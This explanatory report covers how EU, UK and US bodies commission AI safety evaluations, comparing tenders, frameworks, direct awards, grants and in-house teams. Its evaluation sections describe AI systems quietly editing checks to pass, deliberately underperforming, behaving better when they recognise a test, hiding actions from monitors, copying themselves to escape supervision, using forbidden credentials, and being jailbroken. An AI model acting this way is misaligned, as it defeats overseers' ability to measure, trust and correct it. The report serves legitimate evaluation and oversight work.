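# How governments commission AI safety evaluations and use them in the regulatory review of AI agents

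## What a public AI safety evaluation is and who carries it out

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of a product that uses one, to find out whether it could cause serious harm. The companies that develop advanced AI run many such tests before they release a model. An evaluation is public when a government body runs it, pays for it, or relies on someone else's result to decide how to treat the model. "Public" here refers to the government's involvement, not to whether the results are published. In the European Union, the European Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model, test it, and fine a company that refuses. The British and American governments also test leading companies' models, but only with the companies' agreement.

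When the UK government founded its own institute in 2023, it argued for public testing on the grounds that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. It also said that tests touching on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Questions about nerve agents and computer break-ins call for different specialists, and few public bodies employ all of them, so governments also hire outsiders or rely on evaluators whom the companies engage.

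### What an evaluation measures

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives working definitions for most of the terms in this field. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code so that companies could show that they comply with EU law. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on severe risks.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, for example whether it can find a flaw in a program and write the code to exploit it. A propensity evaluation measures what the system tends to do when nobody pushes it towards harm. If a developer asks it to repair a program that keeps failing a check, for example, it might repair the program or quietly edit the check. It is capable of both, and the evaluator measures how often it does each. A safeguard evaluation tests the protections that a company puts around a model, such as training it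 to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Evaluators try to defeat those protections, for instance by finding a wording that gets round the refusals (a "jailbreak") or by training the model further until it stops refusing.

Capability, propensity and safeguard tests can give different results for the same model. A model may be able to write attack code but never do so unasked, and it may refuse a direct request but comply when the user rewords it. Evaluators want the version of the model with the fewest protections for a capability test, because a refusal looks like an inability, but a safeguard test needs a version with its protections in place. Propensity is probably the hardest to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The Code's list of worrying capabilities includes the ability to recognise an evaluation.

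A low capability score is also ambiguous, because the system may be unable to do the task or the evaluators may have failed to bring out its ability to do it. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, more tools, more computing power or extra training. Companies that sign the Code promise to at least match the elicitation a likely misuser could manage, and to use methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming.

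One easy method is to let the model try again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, mentions "pass@5" results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model passes a task under pass@5 if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task one time in five scores 20% on single attempts and about 67% on pass@5, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but the pass@5 score better reflects the danger if an attacker can keep trying and can recognise success, while the single-attempt score better reflects it if one failure would give the attacker away.

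### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It can draft an email asking to move a dentist's appointment to next week, but it can't move the appointment itself. To do that, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop of actions. The model and scaffold together are an agent. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a calendar, a web browser and an email account. The model returns text that names a tool and how to use it ("open the calendar at next Tuesday"). The scaffold carries out that action, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next action. The loop runs until the model outputs text saying the job is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

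The same model can score very differently under two scaffolds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose moving the appointment takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. If one scaffold stops at the first mistake, the agent succeeds only when all ten steps go right, which happens about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). If another scaffold shows the model each mistake and allows one more try, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens once in 400 cases, and the agent finishes the job about 97.5% of the time. In practice, a scaffold does not detect every mistake, a model often repeats its own errors, and an agent cannot always take back an email. The real gap may be smaller or larger, but a score still depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a reader needs to know both to interpret it.

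This is difficult for a regulator because the EU's duties for the most capable AI fall on companies that provide models, but the agent is what acts, and someone else may have written its scaffold. The Code's drafters compromised. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the Code applies to models rather than whole AI systems, but signatories agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may put around the model and the computing power it will have in use. They also agree to test with scaffolding equivalent to what they expect in real use. A customer can still write a better scaffold after the test, in which case the score understates what the model can do with that scaffold.

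A test harness is the software that gives an agent tasks, runs it in a test environment, and records and scores what it does. For the dentist's appointment, a harness might set up an imitation clinic website and inbox, log every action, and check at the end whether the entry in the clinic's diary has moved. Engineers sometimes say "harness" when they mean the scaffold, so it is worth checking which one a published result describes.

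### What EU law asks of the companies

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Some of these models carry systemic risk. Under the legal definition given on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models and can spread at scale through the products that use them. It also has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), a threshold that the European Commission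 says is under review. The Code singles out four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure against digital and physical intrusion. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to conduct its own evaluations a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. Its power to fine these providers began the same day, so it could not enforce the duties during the first year.

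### Three public bodies

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the office's tasks include developing evaluation tools and investigating possible infringements. The office is not a separate legal entity, so the Commission itself decides whether to demand access or impose a fine.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before and after release and publishes some of its evaluation software, including Inspect. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary announced the new name (Kyle, 2025). It has no regulatory powers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) described its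 role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

In the United States, this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was previously the US AI Safety Institute, and its priorities were adjusted when it was renamed, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy. NIST says companies take part voluntarily, and in 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release. The body has since been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes much the same mission.

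### Four ways to obtain an evaluation

A public body that wants to know what a model can do may use its own staff, pay a contractor, appoint an expert under legal powers, or rely on an evaluator the provider has engaged. These arrangements differ in who pays, who controls publication and who has the right to access the model, even though the same person could do the evaluation in every case.

| Route | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can compel access |
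|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | The public body | The public body, within its duties of confidentiality and any agreement with the company | The Commission in the EU; UK AISI and CAISI depend on consent |
| Commissioned contractor | The public body | Whoever the contract names, usually the public body | Not the contractor; only a public body with legal powers |
| Appointed expert | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, with fines for refusal |
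| Provider-engaged evaluator | Normally the provider | Largely the provider | Not the evaluator, who depends on the provider |

A public body has the most control over the questions when its own staff carry out the evaluation, though this does not guarantee access to the model. The EU legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to check compliance if the information it has already requested is insufficient. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. UK AISI and CAISI have no such power. A company can set terms for giving them access and can refuse next time, which plausibly gives it some influence over what they publish, even where no agreement says so.

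A commissioned contractor works for the public body under a contract or grant. The Commission's six-lot tender for technical assistance on AI safety, worth €9.08 million according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, is an example of this arrangement. The contract sets out what the contractor delivers and who may publish it, but it cannot bind an AI company that hasn't signed it. An evaluator that has only a contract can test what any paying customer can access, and needs the provider's consent for anything more.

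Under Article 92 of the AI Act, an appointed expert carries out an evaluation on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can demand the access needed for it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed terms. Access can extend to every level available to the provider's own employees. Experts take on duties of confidentiality, so they are not generally free to disclose alarming findings from a company's confidential material. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation puts the cost on the provider, so the Commission bears it.

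Model providers engage some evaluators themselves. Signatories of the Code agree to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own testing, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they search early and find nobody suitable. The provider gives the evaluators access, information and time, and writes the report on the model. Under the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, it has to publish only a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can ask for the detailed results, so a regulator that relies on this route may see far more than the public does, but it does not design the tests.

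Appointed experts and evaluators engaged by providers differ in legal status as well as funding. In June 2026 the AI Office invited specialists to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators engaged by providers should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) includes a disclaimer that expressly excludes the requirements for the Commission's scientific panel and for the independent experts it may appoint. (The disclaimer cites Article 92(3) for these appointments, but the power is in Article 92(2).) Meeting any standard that comes out of the workshop will not by itself qualify anyone for appointment.

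Contractors and appointed experts are harder to distinguish. The European Commission may choose experts through an open call or from its scientific panel, but its regulation also allows it to appoint them through procurement, which is also how it hires contractors. A firm could build test software for the AI Office under one contract and later evaluate a model as an appointed expert. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation specifies how far a contractor who has not been appointed as an expert may take part when the Commission's own staff test a model under a compulsory access request.

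## Choosing how to fund the work: tenders, direct awards, grants and in-house teams

A public body can buy outside help with an evaluation, give a grant for it, or hire specialists and do the work in-house. Under a procurement contract, the body orders something specific, such as a set of test tasks by a certain date, and can withhold payment if the supplier does not deliver. Under a grant, it supports work proposed by researchers, who usually choose the method and own what they produce.

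The choice is harder for AI evaluations than for most government purchases. AI companies release new models every few months, so a detailed description of a test may be out of date before a supplier signs the contract. Tests also become less useful once their questions are on the internet, because a developer's next model may learn the answers in training, and a high score is then weak evidence of what the model can do.

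### Open tenders, and how the EU buys vehicle tests

In an open tender, the buyer publishes a description of the work, the criteria for choosing a winner and a deadline, and any eligible firm may bid. The buyer checks that bidders meet its minimum requirements and scores their offers on quality, price or both. It then announces the result and normally waits a short time before signing the contract, so that losing bidders can challenge the decision during this "standstill period". The tender documents can also specify who will own the results, so a buyer that wants to keep a set of test questions for itself can make that a condition of bidding.

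The Commission used an open tender for its six-lot AI safety contract. An open tender lets firms the buyer has never heard of bid, and public criteria make favouritism harder. But it is slow, and the buyer has to know what it wants before work starts.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, buys vehicle tests in the same way for market surveillance, in which authorities check that products on sale comply with the rules. The Commission's *Execution of regulatory checks and tests, experimental checks and tests* (2026) gives the result for one lot, on electrical safety. The lot is worth up to €1.5 million over four years, and the whole tender an estimated €7.5 million. Four large testing firms bid and all four won a place, so the Centre can ask them to compete again for each order. It chose them on 25 November 2025 and signed on 5 May 2026, more than five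 months later, which is easily long enough for an AI company to release a new model.

Price counted for 100% of the bid score. This probably makes sense for vehicles, because regulations describe many of the tests in detail and two competent laboratories should get much the same result. Price alone would be a bad way to choose someone to test an agent. Suppose one bidder offers to run each hacking task once with a basic scaffold, and another offers to spend weeks improving the scaffold and make fifty attempts at each task. The first offer is cheaper and will probably produce a lower, more reassuring score for the agent. The buyer can specify the number of attempts and the computing budget, but it can't easily specify skill at elicitation, so it has to score bids on quality too.

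Another part of the vehicle contract applies better to AI. The contractors supply the vehicles they test, so the Centre can test what customers drive rather than a car the manufacturer picked. An AI evaluator can buy ordinary access to a public model and test the product as sold, but that access doesn't include the version with fewer safeguards that many capability tests need.

### Framework contracts, and how the European Central Bank staffs inspections

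A framework contract moves most of the delay to the start. The buyer holds one competition, agrees terms with one or more suppliers, and places orders as needs arise. Each order goes to the next supplier on a ranked list or to the winner of a short competition among the chosen suppliers. A single set of general terms can cover ownership and secrecy for all orders.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, uses this arrangement to find experts for its inspections. Under the ECB's *Expert assessments for on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2026), the contracts run for three years and are extended for a fourth by default. Quality counts for 60% of a bid's score and price for 40%. In the lot on banks' business models, 15 firms bid and 13 won places. The ECB signed contracts with them in late January 2026, and it normally awards orders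 according to the firms' rank. Two other lots cover the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need to hold. That work is perhaps the closest parallel to a regulator checking an AI company's own safety tests, since in both cases an outside expert examines a method that the supervised company designed.

The ECB's right to enter a bank comes from EU law, and the ECB decides who is on the inspection team. The contractors supply expertise and additional staff. The Commission could do the same for AI, since it can also appoint experts through procurement. If it had a ranked list of evaluators under contract before a worrying model appeared, it could place an order without holding a new tender. A long list would also help with conflicts of interest, since the Commission could pass over an evaluator that had recently worked for the model's provider.

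The firms that won places on the ECB's framework include Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and BDO, which recruit from a large accounting profession with common standards and qualifications. Far fewer organisations can test an AI agent for dangerous capabilities, and many of those also work for the companies that build the models. The ECB's framework also has a ceiling of €106 million, more than eleven times the value of the Commission's AI safety tender, although it covers twelve lots, other institutions can use it, and there is no commitment to spend the full amount.

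The United States has a smaller version for AI. In April 2025 NIST asked for bids, due 17 days later, to develop tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) reports that it signed basic ordering agreements with five organisations on 14 August. The agreements have a total ceiling of $3 million and last one year, with four optional years. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* explains that a basic ordering agreement sets the terms for future purchases when the government does not yet know what it will need or what it will cost. NIST has to place separate orders to buy any work.

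SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, holds one of the five. Federal Compass lists SecureBio's first order from NIST, for CAISI's work, as worth $331,800 and dated 17 October 2025. That was almost six months after the request for bids. Later orders should be quicker because the terms are already in place.

The SecureBio case also raises the risk that AI companies have already used the tests a government buys. SecureBio wrote in its review of 2025 that it licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies. Licensing helps pay for its work and puts the tests to use before release, but those companies then know the tests. A government that wants a secret set therefore has to ask the supplier which tests are new and stop it from licensing those to anyone else. SecureBio's consortium won one of the Commission's six lots, and SecureBio (2026) describes a mix of ready-made and custom tests in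 that work.

Britain often uses a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that stays open to new firms. A department sends its request to suppliers on the list, and they bid for the job. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, used one to find a partner for evaluations of cyber and autonomous capabilities. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price 20% and social value 10%. Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won the contract on 1 July 2025. It was worth £5 million in total, double the initial estimate.

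The form for that notice required DSIT to file the contract as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition", because DSIT had sent the request to the list and had not advertised it publicly. A count of direct awards based on that line alone would wrongly include this contract, which had 18 bidders.

This route can be quick. DSIT closed bidding on 5 December 2025 for a study of how to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure, chose RAND Europe two weeks later for £348,959, and set the start for 5 January (DSIT, 2026). Publication can be much slower. In October 2024 the department hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations and "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). That would be a lot for five months of administration, so the sum presumably also paid the people who wrote the tests. The department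 didn't publish the award until October 2025, after the contract had ended in March and too late for anyone outside to question it.

### Direct awards

In a direct award, the buyer picks a supplier without competition. The law allows this only on certain grounds, such as extreme urgency or when no other supplier could do the work. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, the buyer normally publishes a transparency notice that names the supplier and explains the direct award, then publishes an award notice and waits for any standstill period to end before signing. The two sides negotiate who owns the results, and the buyer has less leverage if it has already declared that nobody else can do the work.

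The smallest British case is also the most awkward, because UK AISI's own department, DSIT, chose without competition who would review UK AISI's risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a contract of 2 October 2025 with SaferAI, a Paris organisation. DSIT paid £63,542.92 and received one tender. The legal ground was "absence of competition for technical reasons", and the department repeated that phrase where the form asked for an explanation. The claim may well be true, because few organisations specialise in assessing AI risk, and the sum is small. But a fuller explanation would have taken little effort and made the choice easier to trust.

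DSIT gave much better reasons for its award to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for the 2025/2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. That report reviews the evidence on AI risks, so the contract paid for research and writing rather than tests of a model. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder and a leading AI researcher, as the report's chair, and the writers had to be accountable to him. Hiring them through Mila made them accountable to him. The argument that only Mila would do is coherent, but it depends on ministers' earlier choice of chair. DSIT announced on 23 April 2025 that it intended to make the award. It awarded the £720,000 contract on 19 May, and the earliest date for signing was 2 June.

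The largest of these direct awards pays for a new institution. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a £10.5 million contract (before tax) with the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The centre will develop testing tools, research how to measure the performance of highly capable systems, and help companies that sell AI testing services. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT published the transparency notice and the award notice 31 minutes apart on 7 January 2026. Rivals had until the standstill period ended on 16 January to challenge the choice, and DSIT signed the contract on 21 January.

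A national measurement institute is a reasonable place for this work, since a centre that has to last for years benefits from an established host. The performance targets are weaker, because a centre could meet all of them without producing a test that any government uses. The published indicators require at least three research outputs a year and small numbers of events and joint projects.

The claim that only one supplier can do the work can also go out of date quickly. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) records a £155,011.76 direct award to Rethink Priorities in February 2024, on the ground that, for technical reasons, no one else could supply the tasks. Less than a year and a half later, 18 suppliers competed for the larger evaluation contract that Rethink Priorities UK won. The two jobs were different and the market had probably grown, so the earlier claim may have been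 correct when the department made it. Still, an early award without competition gives a supplier experience that helps it win the next contract.

Dependence on an existing supplier can become a reason for another direct award. In June 2026 the department gave Avella Security a short contract for security and programme support at UK AISI because the work needed "immediate continuity", according to DSIT (2026). A gap in security support could be serious for an institute that handles companies' unreleased models. But a buyer usually knows in advance when a contract will end, and a framework with a second supplier would make it less dependent on the first.

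### Research grants

To award a grant, a funder publishes a topic and conditions, researchers propose projects, and reviewers choose among them. The funder can steer the subject but has little control over the result, so a grant is a poor choice for a test that a regulator needs by a certain date. Grants suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

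Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, ran a call for proposals on assessing general-purpose AI from 10 June to 2 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Applicants had almost four months to write proposals before reviewers could choose between them. The topics in the Commission's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* include forecasting new capabilities, measuring the potential for misuse in areas such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and explaining how capabilities arise inside a model. Projects must share their example benchmarks with model providers as well as policymakers. They must also publish their results openly unless they have a legitimate reason not to, in which case they must explain how providers will get access. These conditions help other scientists check and improve the methods, but they make the call unsuitable for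 secret tests because the companies under test will receive the material.

UK AISI has several grant schemes. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project (AI Security Institute, *AISI Challenge Fund*) from a total of £5 million (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Academic institutions and non-profit organisations in any country can apply (Research Connect, *AISI Challenge Fund*). Under a separate programme on the risks of putting AI into systems such as hospitals and energy grids, UK AISI made 20 grants worth about £4 million in total (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*).

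The Alignment Project is larger and funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that the first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications. The AI Security Institute says recipients can also get help from its researchers, as well as computing power, which matters because experiments on large models are expensive.

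Part of the money comes from AI companies. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million and that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. This seems acceptable for basic research, where other scientists can check the results and the findings help everyone. It would be much harder to defend for a test of one of those companies' models. A public body that takes such money needs to keep it out of its evaluation budget.

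### The American commercial solutions opening

The US Department of Defense can also buy technology by describing a problem and asking companies to propose solutions. On 11 March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a call named Mystic Depot. The agencies wanted a test harness that could assess any AI system, and benchmarks based on government work. Companies had until 24 March to respond, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The harness has to work on classified networks and on networks with no outside connection. ExecutiveGov reported that it also has to support tests of agents and that the benchmarks have to resist gaming.

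The Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026) sets out three phases. A company first sends a short brief, ideally of no more than five pages or fifteen slides, which reviewers judge on its own merits rather than against the others. If the government likes the idea, it may invite the company to pitch, where the company gives a rough price and schedule and declares any limits on the government's use of its intellectual property. A few companies then write full proposals and negotiate an agreement for a prototype. The prototype should generally take no more than two years.

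Commercial firms and non-profit research institutions can take part. Foreign-owned firms can also apply, but they may need security clearances to win. If no non-profit or newcomer to defence contracting plays a significant part, the company may have to pay a third of the cost. The two sides negotiate who may use the data and software, so the government does not automatically own the harness it has paid for.

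This suits a harness well, because software for testing agents will need many changes and nobody can describe the finished product in advance. Short first applications also help small companies, which may have good ideas but no department for writing bids. The danger is that if the prototype succeeds, the government can negotiate a production contract with the same company without further competition. The agencies plan to use the harness in many programmes, so one supplier's methods could end up shaping the way much of the government measures AI. If the harness scores agents badly, the errors could then affect many of those programmes.

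Unlike the Commission's tender, Mystic Depot is meant to show the American agencies which products work well enough for their own use. A vendor that refuses a test can lose the sale. A regulator also has to examine models from companies that aren't trying to sell to it.

### Hiring staff

A public body with its own testing staff can start a test without negotiating a contract, and it keeps the data and the experience. In-house testing is also the safest arrangement for secret test sets because fewer outsiders see them. Even a body that buys most of its evaluations needs some specialists to write the requirements, judge the bids and notice when a contractor's elicitation was poor.

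Qualified in-house evaluators are hard to find. NIST used direct-hire authority, a faster hiring procedure, for a CAISI post designing and running national-security evaluations of biological AI models because of "a severe shortage of candidates". Companies pay more for the same skills, and recruits may need security clearance before they can do the most sensitive work. In-house evaluators may also hesitate to publish criticism of their own institution's methods.

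An agency can extend its team without buying anything. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working on data that its owner wants to keep private, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Such an agreement lets a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with a partner but not pay it, so it works only where both sides want the result.

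### Matching the instrument to the need

Most public bodies will need more than one of these instruments. The order in which they set them up matters, because a framework agreement is of little use in an emergency if the buyer has only just started negotiating it.

| Need | Instrument that fits best | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent test of a new agent | Own staff, or an order under an existing framework; a direct award if neither is available | The terms are already in place, or the buyer can skip the competition | Someone must prepare the framework in advance, and a contract gives no right of access to the model |
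| Secret test set | Own staff, or a framework order that gives the buyer ownership and forbids reuse | Few people see the material | Outsiders cannot easily check its quality, and a supplier may also work for AI companies |
| Basic research on how to measure | Research grant | Researchers can try methods that the funder had not thought of | No guaranteed result or date, and publication exposes the tests |
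| Standing capacity | Permanent staff, with several suppliers on a framework | The staff keep their experience and can judge the contractors' work | Specialists are scarce, and the body pays them even when demand is low |
| Test software that will change as it develops | Commercial solutions opening, or a similar staged purchase | The buyer can see a prototype before it commits to more | The first supplier may become hard to replace |
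| Large programme that the buyer can describe in advance | Open tender, scored mainly on quality | Unknown firms can compete under public criteria | Months pass before work starts |

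## Writing the contract: which risks are covered and what must be delivered

An open tender only works if the buyer can describe what it wants before choosing a supplier. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the notice for tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, divides most of the work by type of harm. Five of the six lots each cover one group of risks from general-purpose AI models, and the sixth pays for software to test agents.

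The contractors help the AI Office to monitor whether companies comply with the AI Act (Article 89) and to evaluate models (Article 92). Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The contractors supply tests and advice that may inform such a request, but the Commission decides whether to make it.

### Budget, timetable and winners

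The Commission announced the tender in spring 2025 with a value of €9.08 million. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives a split by lot that adds up to that sum; SamuelK works for a company that helps firms bid for EU contracts. When the tender opened in July, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (licitatia.ro, 2025), a listing on a Romanian public-tender site, put the estimated value at €9.33 million. The higher figure is less certain because it comes from a commercial listing. The two figures differ by less than 3%, and SamuelK's split does not show which lots account for the difference.

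| Lot | Subject | Budget in the early split | Lead contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0 million | Not found |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not found |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Not found; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group |
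| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | Not found |

The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). Bids were due on 25 August 2025, about six and a half weeks after the July listing. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, announced its win on 2 February 2026. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* gives no lot number but uses the tender's name and describes the sociotechnical work. Searches turned up no lead contractor for the other four lots, though the Commission's award notice may name them.

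Work on the sociotechnical lot began with a meeting in January 2026 and continues to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group. FAR.AI's contract also lasts three years. If all six lots run that long, €9.33 million comes to about €0.52 million per lot per year, which might pay for a handful of specialists and some computing. The Commission's power to evaluate models began in August 2026, so the two known winners had roughly half a year to prepare.

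The funding looks even smaller when several organisations share it. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three members and three subcontractors. FAR.AI leads the consortium, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which reviewed UK AISI's risk methods, works on risk models. GovAI contributes threat modelling, Nemesys Insights has expertise in all four weapon types, and Equistamp builds tests. An equal split of Lot 1's €600,000 a year would give each of the six €100,000, perhaps enough to employ one experienced person. By comparison, DSIT's contract for cyber and autonomous capabilities was worth £5 million, more than the Commission's cyber and loss-of-control lots combined.

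SamuelK complained in July 2025 that the EU's AI tenders usually go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork but little about AI. The two known results partly fit this complaint. AI safety specialists won Lot 1. The other known winner, Technopolis, is a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, but its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

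### Five kinds of harm

Lot 1 covers the risk that a model helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A test of textbook facts is of limited use because a student can look those up without AI. Evaluators learn more from practical problems that normally take laboratory experience to solve. SecureBio will bring in established tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for biological threats that existing tests miss. It will also give tests to human experts, a practice called "human baselining", because a model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing whether experts score 40% or 90%.

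Biology looks better covered than the other weapon types in this lot. SecureBio specialises in it, while FAR.AI lists only Nemesys Insights as a source of chemical, radiological and nuclear expertise. The consortium can presumably hire more specialists, but it would have to pay them from the same budget.

Lot 2 covers cyberattacks. A model might find security holes, write hacking tools, or let one attacker reach many more targets. A typical test puts an agent on an imitation network with a deliberate flaw and checks whether it can copy a protected file. This is probably the easiest of the five risks to score, because the agent either copies the file or doesn't. What the score means for the public is harder to decide, because a highly capable model can also help security teams find flaws. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends on who has access and how fast organisations repair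 their software.

Lot 3 concerns loss of control, which SamuelK summarises as systems that become too autonomous, deceptive or hard to control. Some tests measure whether an agent could escape supervision, for example by copying itself to another computer or hiding an action from a monitor. Others measure whether an agent tends to break rules. For example, evaluators might ask an agent to repair a database but forbid it to use an administrator's password, which they have left where the agent will find it. They then count how often the agent uses the password.

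The count can mislead them if the agent recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings. A model that recognises a test may not mention this in its written reasoning, and then the text alone does not reveal the problem. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would receive such access, but the argument seems right. The need for white-box access also limits what Lot 3 can achieve, because a contract with the Commission does not give evaluators access to the internal workings of an AI company's model.

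Lot 4 covers harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives people in ways that hurt them. Evaluators can ask volunteers for their view on a question, let them talk to a model secretly instructed to change it, and ask again. A second group talks to a model without those instructions, which shows how much people's answers shift without deliberate persuasion. Research ethics severely restrict these tests. A volunteer can lose a few euros in a game and hear the truth afterwards, but no evaluator should try to persuade anyone to give up their savings or stop taking their medication, so the contractor has to estimate serious harms from tests of mild ones.

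Lot 5 covers social harms, such as discrimination and threats to free speech or health, that add up when many people use the same model. A simple test gives a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compares its recommendations. If one group's success rate is one percentage point lower, no individual applicant could notice. But if companies use the model to screen a million applications from that group, 10,000 fewer of them succeed.

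The Code of Practice singles out the risks in Lots 1 to 4, but not those in Lot 5. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk still allows Lot 5 because it includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Thresholds for Lot 5 will be harder to agree on. Almost everyone would say that a model should not help build a nerve agent, but people disagree about how much unequal treatment makes a risk systemic, and a workshop of technical experts can't settle that on the public's behalf.

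### From a risk model to a report

The European Commission set the same tasks for all five risk lots, though the amount of each task varies by lot. An invented example from Lot 2 shows how the tasks fit together.

The contractor first organises workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, specific scenarios and thresholds. Suppose one scenario involves a criminal with little technical skill who uses an agent to break into small medical clinics and lock their patient records for ransom. The agent has to find a clinic with an exposed computer, get in, reach the records and encrypt them. The participants ask which of these steps such a criminal cannot manage today. They might agree that exposed computers and encryption software are easy to find, so the tests should concentrate on getting in and reaching the records.

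They then need a threshold, the level of performance at which the risk becomes unacceptable or at least calls for a closer look. The workshop sets it at 2%. If the criminal can easily try 100 clinics, an agent with a 2% chance of success against each has an 87% chance of breaking into at least one (1 minus 0.98 to the hundredth power). A threshold of 50% would therefore be far too high.

Because the threshold is low, the test requires many attempts. If the contractor builds imitation clinic networks for the agent to attack, an agent with a true success rate of 2% would still fail 50 times in a row about 36% of the time. It would fail 150 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the contractor needs around 150 attempts before a clean record is good evidence that the agent is below the threshold. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the imitation clinics are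 about as hard to attack as real ones.

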